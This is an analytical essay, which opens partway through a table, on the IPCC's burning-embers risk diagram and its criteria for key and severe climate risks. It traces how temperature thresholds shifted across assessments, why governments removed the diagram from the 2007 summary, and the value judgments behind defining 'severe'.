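| Distribution of impacts | 2014: about 0.6; 2022: 0.7–1.0 | 2014: 1.6–2.6; 2018: 1.5–2.0; 2022: 1.5–2.0 | 2014: about 4.6; 2022: 2.0–3.5 |
| Global aggregate impacts | 2014: up to 1.6; 2022: under way at 1.1 | 2014: about 3.6; 2022: 1.5–2.5 | 2014: not assessed; 2022: 2.5–4.5 |
| Large-scale singular events | 2014: 0.6–1.6; 2022: passed by 1.1 | 2001: about 5.5; 2014: 1.6–4.0; 2018: below 2; 2022: 1.5–2.5 | 2014: not reached by 5.6; 2022: 2.5–4.0 |

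The 2001 report has only one entry because it used bands as broad as "below 2 °C" and "above 3 °C", measured from 1990. Zommers and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between that report and later ones. The 2007 report had no diagram to read temperatures from, but Zommers and colleagues cite one comparison of the 2001 and 2007 assessments, in which the average midpoint of the transition to high risk fell from 2.85 to 1.5 °C. They don't state the baseline for those two figures, but if it is the same for both, the fall is 1.35 °C.

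Nearly all the movement is downwards, towards high risk at lower temperatures. Zommers and colleagues attribute most of it to advances in science and a broader literature, though they say a full explanation would need more analysis. The case that new evidence lowered the threshold is strongest for singular events. In 2001 the IPCC judged that the risk would become high at about 5.5 °C. Researchers then found that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets had both lost ice during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of instability. These findings are about the harm itself and would have lowered the threshold under any of the definitions.

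Definitions explain some of the other changes. Between 2007 and 2014, the column for extreme weather moved slightly towards less risk at a given temperature. Zommers and colleagues think this was probably due in part to the new rule that authors must be able to attribute impacts to climate change. In 2022, all five columns included purple, which marks very high risk. Three of them had no purple in 2014 because the earlier authors had not assigned them very high risk at any temperature they considered, so the change does not mean that three new dangers had appeared.

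Estimates of past warming have also changed. In 2022 the authors raised the temperature range for moderate risk in the "distribution of impacts" category by about 0.2 °C, partly because the IPCC had revised its estimate of how much the world had warmed up to 1986–2005. Such corrections are small compared with the shifts of about 1 °C elsewhere in the table.

Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on its predecessor, so changes in the diagram could reflect new judges as well as new evidence. Separating the two effects would require a current team to colour the diagram using only the literature of 2001. Even without this test, the large shifts in the column for singular events are convincing as responses to evidence, but a shift of two or three tenths of a degree could have several causes. The temperature at which risk to unique systems becomes very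 high fell from about 2.6 °C to 1.2–2.0 °C. This change is harder to interpret because much of the evidence cited for 2.6 °C already concerned warming of about 2 °C.

### A database of every ember

Besides the five reasons for concern, the IPCC now draws embers for many other subjects, including wildfire, heat deaths and the state of particular fisheries. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) collects all the embers in one database with a public website. The database holds about 150 embers besides the reasons for concern, and almost 90% of all embers come from the round of reports that ended in 2023. The IPCC has published the numbers behind the colours only since 2018, so for older diagrams the compilers used temperatures measured from the drawings, with an error of about 0.1 °C.

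To combine the embers, they gave each risk level a number, from 0 for undetectable to 3 for very high. They excluded the reasons for concern themselves and cases that assume a high level of adaptation, which left 121 embers. The median risk rises from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2 °C in the regional chapters, and between 1.5 and 2.3 °C in the global ones. In the regional chapters, half the risks are very high by about 3.2 °C.

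These results closely match the 2022 columns for distribution and aggregate impacts, which is some reassurance that the five columns reflect the more detailed work in the rest of the reports. The match is not independent confirmation, because IPCC authors made both sets of judgments from overlapping literature. Coverage is also uneven. Asia and South America have no regional embers, and only about a quarter of the risks have versions for more than one level of adaptation.

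Numbering the risk levels also involves a choice. If high risk scores 2 and moderate risk scores 1, an average treats one high risk as equal to two moderate ones. Marbaix and colleagues point this out and rely more on the median, which only requires ranking the levels. They also note that the scale stops at "very high", so the average can't reflect further worsening of risks already at that level.

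The database also records the experts' confidence, which was high or very high for about 40% of the transitions and low for about 15%. Most of the low-confidence transitions were to very high risk. For many embers, the reasons behind the temperatures are scattered through long chapters, and for some they may be impossible to recover without records of the discussions. The first diagram had the same gap more than twenty years earlier.

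### From colours to a probability of danger

In 2004, Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote that year's concept paper on Article 2, used the 2001 diagram to calculate the probability of "dangerous" climate change, which the diagram does not show. According to Mahony and Hulme, Mastrandrea and Schneider marked the temperature at which each of the five columns turns red and treated the five temperatures as estimates of a single threshold of dangerous interference.

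As an invented example, suppose the columns turn red at 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C and carry equal weight. If the world warms by 1.7 °C, it has passed one of the five thresholds, so the probability of danger is 20%. At 3.5 °C it has passed three, and the probability is 60%. Mastrandrea and Schneider combined such thresholds with a model's projections of warming. They varied how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how much economic damage warming does, and how heavily to discount future costs. They concluded that stronger climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous interference from about 45% to nearly zero.

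The part of the calculation that concerns warming is ordinary forecasting under uncertainty. The part that concerns danger depends on a more doubtful assumption, that the spread between the five columns represents uncertainty about a single quantity. That would make sense for five thermometers in one room, which all measure the same temperature, but the five columns describe different harms. If the column for unique systems is red at 1.7 °C, experts expect widespread harm to things like reefs at that temperature, which is different from a 20% chance that the world as a whole is in danger.

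Mastrandrea and Schneider defended the step on the grounds that the columns condensed the judgment of dozens of IPCC lead authors, so the red zones amounted to a consensus estimate of dangerous interference. But the lead authors had agreed only on where harm becomes greater or more widespread, and left readers to judge where it becomes dangerous. The probability also depends on features of the diagram unrelated to the climate. If the 2001 team had kept to the three categories in its early drafts, each would have counted for a third instead of a fifth. If the finished diagram was redder than the team had agreed, the probability of danger came out too high.

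The number could also be read more modestly, with 60% meaning only that three of the five concerns have turned red. People differ over which concern matters most, so equal weights would then be a value judgment, which a reader could replace with another. The comparison between policies is more reliable than the 45% figure, because less warming can never cross more of the thresholds, wherever they are and however they are weighted.

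## Why was the diagram left out of the 2007 summary?

The authors who wanted an updated burning-embers diagram in the IPCC's 2007 report drew it too late to include in their own chapter. They could offer it only for the Summary for Policymakers, where every government has a say, and some did not want it. Several of the authors blamed countries that depend on fossil fuels. But some scientists also disliked the diagram because they thought it relied too heavily on its authors' judgment.

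### What governments asked the authors to change

In 2004 the IPCC told the team writing the relevant chapter to update the five reasons for concern and to assess "key vulnerabilities", with Article 2 in mind. Stephen Schneider was one of the authors in charge. That year he had used the 2001 diagram to calculate a probability of danger.

Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the draft. Mahony, who analysed them for his thesis, found that the United States wrote 39% of them, the European Union 18% and Pakistan 8%. The US comments averaged 60 words, compared with 16 for Pakistan's, and made up more than half of the text the authors received. The US often disputed the chapter's concepts, while smaller countries, which had fewer staff to spare, mostly corrected wording or asked for more about their own ecosystems.

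One US reviewer wrote that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and that the authors should delete it unless they rewrote it significantly. The reviewer wanted them to describe the vulnerabilities without saying which amounted to dangerous interference, and pointed out that they had called such verdicts inappropriate on the chapter's second page. A US comment also quoted Pachauri's 2003 warning against policy prescription. The authors answered that they had taken care to separate scientific judgments from normative ones, and that the IPCC had instructed them to address Article 2.

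The dispute was over how close an assessment could come to defining "dangerous" while leaving the final judgment to others. Nobody in this exchange claimed that science could define the term. Finland and China praised the draft for saying that it could not, and China asked the authors to keep that sentence.

Some governments also objected to a sentence in the draft that said value judgments are subjective but that ethical, moral or religious arguments may inform them, citing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. France found the sentence out of place in a scientific report. The United States said it would lead to discussions of theology and urged the IPCC to "stick to science instead". These objections go further than the panel's own rule, which stops authors from making the value judgment but not from describing how people make one. According to Mahony, the authors trimmed the normative implications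 from their text.

### The EU's limit under another name

The draft also contained a graph of the probability that the world would pass a threshold of dangerous interference under different emissions scenarios. The threshold was 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, which the European Union had adopted as a policy goal in 1996. The authors labelled it "DAI-EU", for dangerous anthropogenic interference as the EU saw it. Australia called the graph useful but asked them to remove the label, because the EU's endorsement was a political as well as a scientific judgment. The authors agreed, and the published chapter shows the same limit measured from 1990, with the label "representative threshold of 1.4°C".

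The new label made the chapter look less political, but it also removed the reason for the number. The EU had chosen 2 °C as its limit, and graphing the chance of exceeding that limit doesn't recommend it. The word "representative" suggests that the number came from the evidence, and readers can't tell that the EU chose it unless they convert the baseline. Germany had meanwhile asked for more attention to impacts below 2 °C, partly because politicians were discussing that limit. The authors replied that individual policy goals were beyond the chapter's scope, but they kept the EU's limit on their graph.

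### From a dinner to the Brussels plenary

The draft that governments reviewed still included the 2001 embers diagram, next to updated text. Australia suggested adding a new version. The authors answered that they could defend the written discussion, and implied that a new figure would have to wait for the findings of the whole report. Some of them also told Mahony and Hulme that they had been reluctant to adopt the old framework wholesale, because they had to assess a literature that was growing and changing quickly.

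Late in the process, a small group of American authors who had worked on the diagram before decided over dinner to propose an update. The chapter was by then closed to new figures, so they planned to submit it for the summary. Because a summary has to be consistent with its underlying chapters, delegates could now object that the chapters contained no matching figure.

Working Group II met in Brussels from 2 to 6 April 2007 to approve the summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), a report by a service that covers environmental negotiations, describes the debate over the diagram. Germany, Austria and Spain asked for it in plenary. On Wednesday morning, a smaller group negotiating the tables of impacts discussed it. Switzerland said it was too vague. Italy supported it as a figure that policymakers already knew from 2001. The United States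 asked for time to consider it and proposed putting it in the Synthesis Report instead. Spain replied that the two documents had different readers. On Thursday the working group agreed to leave the diagram out.

The meeting was due to end on Thursday, but delegates reached the final two of the summary's five sections only after ten that evening. They worked through the night and finished on Friday afternoon, 19 hours late. Supporters of any contested item therefore had little time to win over its opponents. Besides the embers diagram, delegates dropped a map of water runoff, and they gave up on a table of regional impacts after a group had spent two hours on Africa alone.

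Delegates at the same meeting also removed the summary's reference to Article 2. A draft sentence explained that assessing key vulnerabilities could help decision makers identify levels and rates of climate change that might be dangerous interference. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to delete the sentence. Russia, Belgium, Austria and the United Kingdom were among those who wanted to keep it, and a lead author quoted the working group's mandate, which specifically covered Article 2. Delegates settled on a British proposal that the assessment was meant "to help decision makers make appropriate responses to the risks of climate change". Because that description fits almost any part of an IPCC report, readers could no longer tell from the final text that this part addressed the question the convention had left open.

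### A second attempt in Valencia

Governments met again in November to approve the Synthesis Report, where the United States had suggested putting the diagram. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007) reports that the US delegation raised objections there too. The delegation argued that the section on the reasons for concern did not match the outline governments had agreed in 2004, and that "key vulnerabilities" was too new and complicated a term for the summary. A group set up to deal with the section met seven times.

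Belgium asked for a figure comparing past and future reasons for concern. This time the authors themselves said it would be difficult to produce. Delegates settled for an existing figure on the risks to ecosystems at different temperatures, saying it covered the same point. However, ecosystems are only part of what the embers diagram shows.

Governments left the diagram out in April, but by the end of the year they had accepted its main message in writing. The Synthesis Report's summary kept its reference to Article 2 and said that determining what is dangerous involves value judgments, while science can supply criteria for judging which vulnerabilities are "key". It also said that the five reasons for concern were stronger than in 2001.

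### Four governments, or a fair objection?

In his memoir, which Mahony quotes, Schneider named the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the diagram's main opponents and described them as big producers and users of fossil fuels. He told Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times* that they had called the diagram "too much of a judgment". He thought this illogical, because the 2001 version was also a judgment and the update followed the same reasoning. He believed these governments could accept the text because words have less force than a colourful chart. *Keep it subdued*, a post about Revkin's article on the New Zealand climate blog Hot Topic, adds that five other IPCC authors corroborated his account and that several regretted not having pushed harder.

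That is strong testimony, but the record of the meeting supports only part of it. In the discussion of the diagram, Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes doubts to the United States and Switzerland and does not mention China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The Bulletin's summary is short and leaves a great deal out, so this doesn't refute Schneider. It does show that the four countries did not always act as a bloc, since Russia was on the other side over Article 2. Fossil-fuel interests also don't easily explain Switzerland's complaint. China had already stressed in its review comments that defining danger requires value judgments, so an objection to "judgment" was at least consistent with its earlier position.

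The doubts came from scientists as well as governments. *Climate 'Embers' Burning Brighter* (2009), which draws on interviews with lead authors, describes scientists who found the colour bars too vague or subjective and governments that found them too unnerving. Mahony and Hulme report that people in the hierarchy of Working Group II also disliked the framework.

The authors then sent the updated diagram to *Nature* and *Science*, where no government had a vote, but neither journal published it. The reviewers made much the same criticism as the delegates in Brussels. Their complaints included "the subjective nature" of the work and a lack of traceability, because readers could not follow how the authors had got from the evidence to the colours. Whatever the delegates' motives, the reviewers had a point, since the 2001 team had kept no systematic record of its decisions.

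### Do countries differ in what they accept as objective?

Mahony thinks economic interests are too simple an explanation. He argues that governments disagree about what makes a judgment objective, drawing on Sheila Jasanoff, who compares how countries use science in public decisions. In the United States, where the parties to a dispute often distrust each other, officials rely on numbers for credibility and try to avoid showing personal judgment. American law also tends not to restrict an activity until somebody has shown that it is dangerous. German officials seek objectivity by bringing together all the relevant viewpoints, and the precautionary principle, which began in German environmental law, encourages them to act on early signs of harm.

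This fits the two governments' comments on the draft of the 2001 chapter. In its review, the US called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and asked the authors not to imply that it was good enough to inform policymakers. Germany thought the diagram too reassuring. It wrote that corals were already bleaching and glaciers already shrinking, and questioned why substantial harm should begin only after another 1–2 °C of warming. It also worried that in black and white the embers would seem to show serious effects starting at 2 or 3 °C. The German reviewer objected to where the experts had put the colours, but not to the use of expert judgment.

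Mahony's argument explains why the Americans complained about judgment in particular. It explains less well why the complaint succeeded in 2007, since US reviewers had made much the same complaint before the 2001 summary, which still included the diagram. His evidence about national styles is also thin in places. He could not tell whether a given comment came from an official or from an outside expert the government had consulted. One frequent US representative at the IPCC, Indur Goklany of the Department of the Interior, had written a book against the precautionary principle for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The apparent national style may partly reflect the views of a few people who wrote many comments. Interests and habits can also work together, because a delegation that wants a figure removed will naturally choose an objection that its colleagues at home find respectable.

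One clear procedural difference between the two reports is that in 2001 the diagram was in the chapter, although only in shades of grey, and the authors could point to it there. In 2007 they could not, and supporters had about a day to get every opponent to agree. The politics still mattered, since somebody had to raise the objection. An earlier start would have taken away the opponents' easiest argument, but it would not have guaranteed success, since the regional table was in the draft summary from the beginning and was still dropped.

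A commentary in Grist argued that the episode was partly reassuring, because if a few reluctant governments can keep a result out, whatever remains must be credible, and readers alarmed by the reports can be confident that their alarm is justified. That is a reason to trust the warnings that remain, but a missing warning doesn't show that the evidence for it was weak.

### Publication in 2009

The diagram appeared in February 2009 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *Assessing dangerous climate change* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009). Most of the fifteen authors had worked on the 2007 chapter. They put the 2001 embers beside the new ones to show the red reaching down to lower temperatures, and acknowledged that the positions of the colors rested on their own judgment. They also followed an IPCC convention by declining to rate the importance of each threatened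 system, which they left to decision makers.

The publicity was less restrained. *Risks of global warming have been underestimated* (2009), a press release from the Potsdam Institute (PIK), where one of the authors worked, said the diagram showed how the world could cross "the borderline to dangerous climate change" much earlier than people had thought, though the diagram has no such borderline. The institute's director, John Schellnhuber, said the new version showed that the EU's 2 °C target was an absolute minimum, and that governments would fail badly if they did not recognise this at the Copenhagen conference that December. A Greenpeace article from the same year told readers to run a finger along the 3 °C line of the 2001 diagram and concluded that current policy had put the world in the "danger zone".

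So the American reviewers' worry had some basis. People readily treat red as the start of danger, and then draw a conclusion about policy that the authors had avoided. *Threshold, budget and deadline*, an article on how people talk about climate targets, notes that the IPCC never explicitly prescribed 1.5 or 2 °C, but argues that the embers played a critical part in establishing the idea of a temperature threshold. The risk of misreading is a better reason to state clearly what red means than to withhold the diagram, because campaigners can add their own verdict to a written summary just as easily.

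The diagram was also better received in Washington. In 2010 Gary Yohe, one of the fifteen authors, published a version for the United States that added a column on national security, compiled with the Department of Defense. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, showed the paper to the president. Mahony attributes this success to the new column, which matched the way military planners already think about unlikely but very damaging events. The change of administration is at least as likely an explanation, since American ideas about objectivity can hardly have changed much in the three years since 2007.

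### What had changed by 2014

The embers returned in the 2014 report, and because they appeared in the chapter as well as the summary, the procedural objection of 2007 no longer applied. The authors could also build on a version from a scientific journal, which matters because the IPCC assesses published work, and they could offer written definitions of the risk levels to anyone who thought the colours vague. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management*, an article on managing climate risk in Austria, describes how Working Group II gave risk and risk management a much larger place in that round of reports, so a chart of risk levels now suited the report.

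The political setting was different too. In 2010 the parties to the climate convention had adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C, so publishing a diagram of the risks on either side of 2 °C could no longer look like choosing a limit for them.

The role of judgment had changed much less. The authors published their detailed account of how they had placed the colours only in 2017, so the journal reviewers' demand for traceability was still largely unmet when governments approved the new diagram. This suggests that subjectivity was not the only reason the old diagram was left out.

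## What makes a risk "key" or "severe"?

The IPCC calls a climate risk "key" if it could become severe, and regards key risks as the ones that matter most for interpreting "dangerous" in Article 2. It has published three sets of criteria for identifying them, in 2007, 2014 and 2022. Nearly every criterion combines something researchers can measure with a value judgment. In 2022 the IPCC chose not to apply the criterion that depends most on values, the importance of what is at risk.

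### The seven criteria of 2007

The 2007 report used the term "key vulnerabilities", and used it loosely. As the IPCC (2007) explained, a vulnerability could be a system such as a low-lying island, an impact such as the flooding of coastal cities, or a mechanism such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC authors' first draft had six criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities were key, which they called "objective and subjective". Their second draft added distribution and put "importance" in quotation marks, which they later removed. The published list has seven:

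- Magnitude combines the scale of an impact, such as the number of people it affects, with its intensity.
- Timing covers how soon the harm arrives and how suddenly.
- Persistence and reversibility concern whether the harm lasts, as a near-permanent drought would, and whether anything can undo it.
- Likelihood is the probability of the harm, which the authors considered together with their confidence in the estimate.
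- Potential for adaptation is the scope for people or ecosystems to adjust.
- Distribution is how unevenly the harm falls on regions and groups.
- Importance is how much the system at risk matters to people.

The IPCC (2007) described the criteria of magnitude, timing and persistence as largely factual, and said that judgments about importance, fairness and how much risk to accept involve values. It also acknowledged that choosing which factual criteria to use is partly a value judgment.

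The factual criteria depend on values in another way, because somebody has to decide how much each measurement matters. For example, researchers can estimate when an ice sheet will retreat, and the IPCC cited a proposal that the melting of ice shelves over the next 100 to 200 years could commit West Antarctica to a slow, irreversible loss of ice long afterwards. Whether that risk counts as key depends on how much weight a person gives to harm in the distant future.

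The IPCC also treated assumptions about how well adaptation will work as value judgments, which seems only half right. Whether people would accept living behind a sea wall is a question of values, but whether the wall will hold is a factual question, even if experts disagree about it.

### What changed in 2014 and 2022

In 2014 the IPCC's *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities* distinguished key vulnerabilities from key risks and set criteria for each. The five criteria for a key vulnerability were exposure to climate hazards, the importance of the system, limited ability to cope and adapt, persistent conditions that are hard to change, and susceptibility to several stresses at once, such as a drought during a civil war. The four criteria for a key risk were large magnitude, high probability (taking timing into account), irreversible or persistent causes, and limited ability to reduce either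 the hazard or the vulnerability, though a risk did not have to meet all four.

Some readers of the 2013 draft found the criteria hard to follow, according to the comments that the IPCC (2013) published with the authors' replies. Katharine Mach, who worked in Working Group II's technical support unit, pointed out that the summary of key risks did not make clear how much each criterion had counted for each risk. The authors answered that explaining this would make the text and table much longer. A reader could therefore learn that a risk was both probable and irreversible, but not which had mattered more in the authors' judgment.

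The 2022 chapter by O'Neill and colleagues reduced the list to magnitude, likelihood, timing and ability to respond. Magnitude now included irreversibility, the chance of crossing a tipping point, and knock-on effects in other places or sectors. How much weight each criterion carried was still a matter of judgment in each case, though in general a risk was higher the more criteria it met.

| Criterion | Where it appears | What researchers can measure | What needs a value judgment |
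|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2007, 2014, 2022 | Deaths, land, money or species lost | Which losses to count and how to compare them |
| Likelihood | 2007, 2014, 2022 | The probability of harm, where the evidence allows | How small a chance is still too much |
| Timing | 2007, 2014 (with probability), 2022 | When harm arrives and how fast it grows | How much later harm counts beside earlier harm |
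| Persistence and irreversibility | 2007, 2014; in 2022 under magnitude and timing | How long harm lasts and whether recovery is possible | Whether a small permanent loss is worse than a large temporary one |
| Ability to adapt or respond | 2007, 2014, 2022 | Whether a measure works and what it costs | Whether life after adapting is acceptable |
| Distribution | 2007; in 2014 under magnitude | Who suffers the harm | Whether uneven harm is worse |
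| Importance | 2007; 2014 for vulnerabilities; in 2022 left to others | How many people depend on the system | What the system is worth |

### Can assessors leave out importance?

The 2007 report illustrated importance with two equally large mountain snowpacks. One supplies meltwater to many people downstream, and the other supplies few. Their physical loss would be identical, but most people would regard the first as more important. This comparison is fairly easy because nearly everybody values people's livelihoods. It is harder to compare the first snowpack with a forest that is the only home of several rare species.

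In 2014 the IPCC argued that judgments of importance are less subjective when the survival of a society or an ecosystem is at stake. This is reasonable for societies, since almost everyone thinks the survival of a people matters a great deal, but less convincing for ecosystems, which people value very differently. When O'Neill and colleagues restated the 2014 criteria in their 2017 review, they no longer listed importance separately, but asked whether the consequences were large, "taking into account the importance of affected systems".

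The IPCC's 2022 report went further and declined to judge how important each risk is, because importance depends on values, which differ between people and change over time. The report noted that some people care a great deal about preserving historic buildings and others do not, and that a commuter railway matters more to some households than to others.

*Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, the chapter's methods document by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, shows how hard this was to put into practice. Its guidelines for the assessment teams still list importance as the first of five criteria, but the accompanying form included a note to teams that there was "no need to mark this one". By then the chapter authors had chosen which risks to nominate, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without some view of what was worth protecting.

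### From 122 risks to eight groups

The regional and sectoral chapters proposed 122 key risks. Where possible, they drew on projections that covered future hazards, exposure, vulnerability and adaptation. Where such studies were lacking, they relied on present vulnerability and the expectation that hazards would become more frequent or intense.

Eight synthesis chapter authors then scored how well each risk fitted into a set of candidate groups, eight from the 2014 report and ten from an earlier draft. A score of 1 meant some fit and 3 meant a very good fit. Two lead authors used the scores to propose a shorter list, which the whole chapter team revised and then discussed with authors from other chapters. They settled on eight "representative key risks" in March 2020. The scores measured only how well a risk matched a category and did not rank the risks by severity.

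A team of four to nine people assessed each group, and nearly fifty took part altogether. The teams first had to define "severe" for their own subject, stating the criteria and measures they used. They then looked for the combinations of warming, exposure or vulnerability, and adaptation that would make the risk severe during this century. The definitions varied a good deal:

| Representative key risk | What the team counted as severe |
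|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts | Irreversible, long-term loss of land, ecosystem services, livelihoods, well-being or culture; no global numerical threshold |
| Land and ocean ecosystems | Several tests, including significant risk of losing a tenth or more of species, or the death of over half of a population |
| Critical infrastructure | Frequent, widespread breakdown of services; for direct damage, costs several times present levels |
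| Living standards | Yearly economic losses as large as in the worst past recessions; tens to hundreds of millions more people in poverty or with disrupted livelihoods |
| Human health | For deaths, a sustained rise of more than about 2–4 per 10,000 people a year |
| Food security | Tens to hundreds of millions more undernourished people |
| Water security | A billion more people with chronic water scarcity; over 100 million people affected by floods a year; cultural losses defined locally |
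| Peace and human mobility | At least 1,000 extra battle deaths in a country in a year; no simple threshold for forced movement |

Many of the numbers come from events that people already consider very bad. The economic team used the recession of 2008–2009, when world output fell by about 5%, and the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it fell by about 3%. The threshold for armed conflict is the conventional definition of a war. Such benchmarks are sensible because they rely on judgments that society has already made, but the teams still chose which ones to use.

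A death also counts for more under some benchmarks than others. In a country of 50 million people, the health team's threshold would require at least about 10,000 extra deaths a year, while 1,000 battle deaths would make a conflict severe. The conflict team had reasons for a lower threshold, since wars can escalate quickly and also cause hunger, disease and displacement, but a tenfold difference is hard to derive from evidence. The food team cited an estimate of about 54 deaths per million people from changes in food supply and diet at about 2 °C of warming. That is roughly half a death per 10,000, which the health team would not have called severe for the world as a whole.

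The coastal team decided against a global number because communities differ in which risks they find tolerable and how far they can adapt. This avoids imposing one standard on everyone, from Arctic villages to large port cities. Without such a number, however, readers can't easily check whether the team applied its definition consistently, or work out what would follow from a different definition.

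### Heat deaths, criterion by criterion

Heat deaths make a good test case because researchers can count them and the health team gave a threshold. The team measured severity by the rise in the crude mortality rate, meaning deaths per 10,000 people a year at all ages, which gives every death the same weight. Someone who cares more about lost years of life would count a child's death as worse than a ninety-year-old's, and could rank heat differently against other dangers while accepting the same data.

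To judge magnitude, the team relied partly on a study that projected up to 7 additional heat deaths per 10,000 people a year worldwide by 2100, assuming high warming, a highly vulnerable society and some adaptation. With medium warming and the same kind of society, the figure falls to about 1. The team's threshold for severity was 2–4, so only the high-warming outcome counts as severe.

The threshold came from two comparisons. Road accidents kill about 1.6 people per 10,000 a year, and COVID-19 was killing about 4 per 10,000 a year as of April 2021. At today's world population, a rate of 1 per 10,000 means about 800,000 deaths a year. Two people could accept both projections and still disagree about the threshold. One might say that societies tolerate more than 800,000 road deaths a year, so the medium-warming outcome is bad but not severe. The other might answer that people accept road deaths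 in return for being able to travel, whereas many of the people killed by heat will have gained little from the emissions.

Likelihood is more a matter for research. The chapter gives medium confidence to the finding that heat deaths would become severe with high warming and high vulnerability (a table in the methods document gives the same finding high confidence, without explaining the difference). But the finding doesn't include the probability that the world will become that hot or remain that vulnerable. A government would need estimates of both, and would then have to decide how large a chance of 7 deaths per 10,000 to accept.

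The worst figures are for the end of the century, so assessing timing means deciding how much the deaths of people not yet born should count today. Assessing the ability to respond is partly factual, because researchers can study how many lives air conditioning and better health care would save. But deciding whether a city has coped successfully if its people survive by staying indoors all summer is a value judgment.

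Finally, somebody has to choose the group over which to calculate the rate. The health team also applied its global threshold to smaller groups. It judged that a rise of only 5% in deaths from diarrhoea among infants in Africa would be severe, because their death rate is already so high. Those extra deaths would fall far below the threshold if they were averaged over the whole world. The team was right to look at infants separately, because in many cases an average hides the people at greatest risk. But the choice also reflects the view that heavy harm to one group matters even when the global total is small.

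### Severe risks without high warming

For most of the eight groups, severe risks on a global scale require high warming (emissions scenarios that lead to about 3.0–6.2 °C by the end of the century) together with high vulnerability, low adaptation or both. But O'Neill and colleagues also found widespread risks that become severe at only 1.5–2 °C if vulnerability is high or adaptation is low. These include poverty, water scarcity, forced movement of people, and the loss of species on islands. They found with high confidence that severe risks to particular places or groups always required high exposure or vulnerability, or low adaptation, but not always high warming.

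Water scarcity is an example. About 1.6 billion people already live with chronic scarcity, defined as less than 1,000 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person a year. The water team set the threshold for severe risk at an additional billion people. At 2 °C of warming, climate change alone could add 800 million to 3 billion, so most of that range is above the threshold even if people are no more exposed or vulnerable than they are now.

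Reducing vulnerability can greatly reduce harm at the same temperature. The chapter cites a study in which low vulnerability cut deaths and economic losses from floods by 69–96%. In another, it cut deaths from intestinal infections linked to temperature late in the century from more than 80,000 a year to fewer than 7,000. The risk of war could even decline as the world warms, if governance and living standards improve enough.

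A temperature alone therefore can't mark where danger begins, as the hunger projections in the 2017 review suggested. Even if the world stays within a temperature limit, places that are poor or badly protected could still suffer severe harm. The authors say that some communities on tropical and polar coasts are already suffering severe impacts, and that some key risks may already amount to dangerous interference.

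Limiting warming still matters, because even ambitious adaptation may not protect communities that depend on coral reefs or Arctic ice. A temperature limit also reduces many hazards at once, which no local flood defence can do. But the finding shows that a government cannot deal with danger just by choosing a temperature.

It also complicates the link to Article 2, which concerns human interference with the climate, not poverty or bad planning. The United States argued in its comments on the 2013 draft that a chapter so closely tied to Article 2 should include only risks attributable to human-caused climate change. The authors replied that they had tightened the attribution, but that a heatwave or flood is only a hazard unless it affects something vulnerable. The 2022 guidelines addressed the same problem by directing teams to assess how much climate change adds to a risk, not the total amount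 of hunger or disease. That keeps the assessment within the subject of the convention, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a flood is severe both because the climate has changed and because a city allowed building on its flood plain.

### Is the selection itself a value judgment?

Calling an impact severe is a value judgment, as it was for the embers, and the panel has largely accepted that choosing which risks are key is one too. In 2007 it presented its key vulnerabilities as examples for policymakers, not a complete list, and stated that no single metric could determine their ranking. In 2014 it wrote that key risks have a "normative component", because societies may rank the same losses differently. It also described scientists' views on acceptable warming as "just one valuable perspective".

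The 2022 authors reply that their judgments are open to inspection. They used common criteria, published each team's definition of "severe", and stated that the conclusions depend on those definitions. Under the guidelines, teams were to specify for whom a risk was severe, partly to avoid "westernised value judgements", and were not to imply that a local risk to a small number of people was unimportant.

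This answer works well where a team gave a number. A reader who thinks that 1 heat death per 10,000 is already severe can go back to the projections and reach a different conclusion. The answer works less well for the coasts, where there is no number to change, and it can't help with risks that never reached the list.

India raised a version of that last problem in 2013. It counted 680 references in the draft chapter. Of these, 98 were by the chapter's own authors and only 15 were about developing countries, though India estimated that about half of the relevant literature concerned them. The authors replied that they had tried to represent the relevant literature. India did not explain how it had classified the articles, so its figures are hard to check. But the 2022 infrastructure team also reported a shortage of quantified studies, particularly on the Global South, and publishing a definition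 of "severe" doesn't fill such gaps.

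## Dangerous for whom: does total harm count, or who bears it?

In the IPCC's 2014 assessment, the risk from unevenly distributed impacts becomes high between about 1.6 and 2.6 °C of warming, but the risk from global aggregate impacts becomes high only at about 3.6 °C. A government that judges danger by harm to the worst-affected places will therefore find high risk at least one degree sooner than a government that looks at the world total. Both can accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. That disagreement affects every attempt to express climate damage as a single number.

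### The same kind of loss in two colours

Part of the gap comes from differences in the evidence. The 2014 report based its distribution column mainly on crops and water. It projected that, without adaptation, production of wheat, rice and maize would fall by the time local temperatures had risen 2.6 °C, with the heaviest losses in Africa, South Asia, and Central and South America, although some places could benefit. In a world total, a better harvest in one region offsets a worse one elsewhere. The report based high risk in the aggregate column on species loss because too few studies had estimated economic damage beyond 3 °C, as O'Neill and colleagues noted in their 2017 review. For warming of 1.9–3.0 °C, central estimates of economic losses ranged from zero to 3% of world output.

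Similar evidence can lead to different risk ratings, depending on how the harm is framed. One assessment of nearly 17,000 species found that at about 2 °C of warming, 24–50% of birds, 22–44% of amphibians and 15–32% of corals would face an increased risk of extinction. In the aggregate column, that counts as moderate risk. In the column for unique and threatened systems, a similar projection helped to justify a rating of very high risk from about 2.6 °C. The ratings can reasonably differ, because a region can lose all its desert plants while the world loses only a fraction of its species. Still, a reader who saw only one column would get a very different idea of how bad these losses are from a reader who saw only the other.

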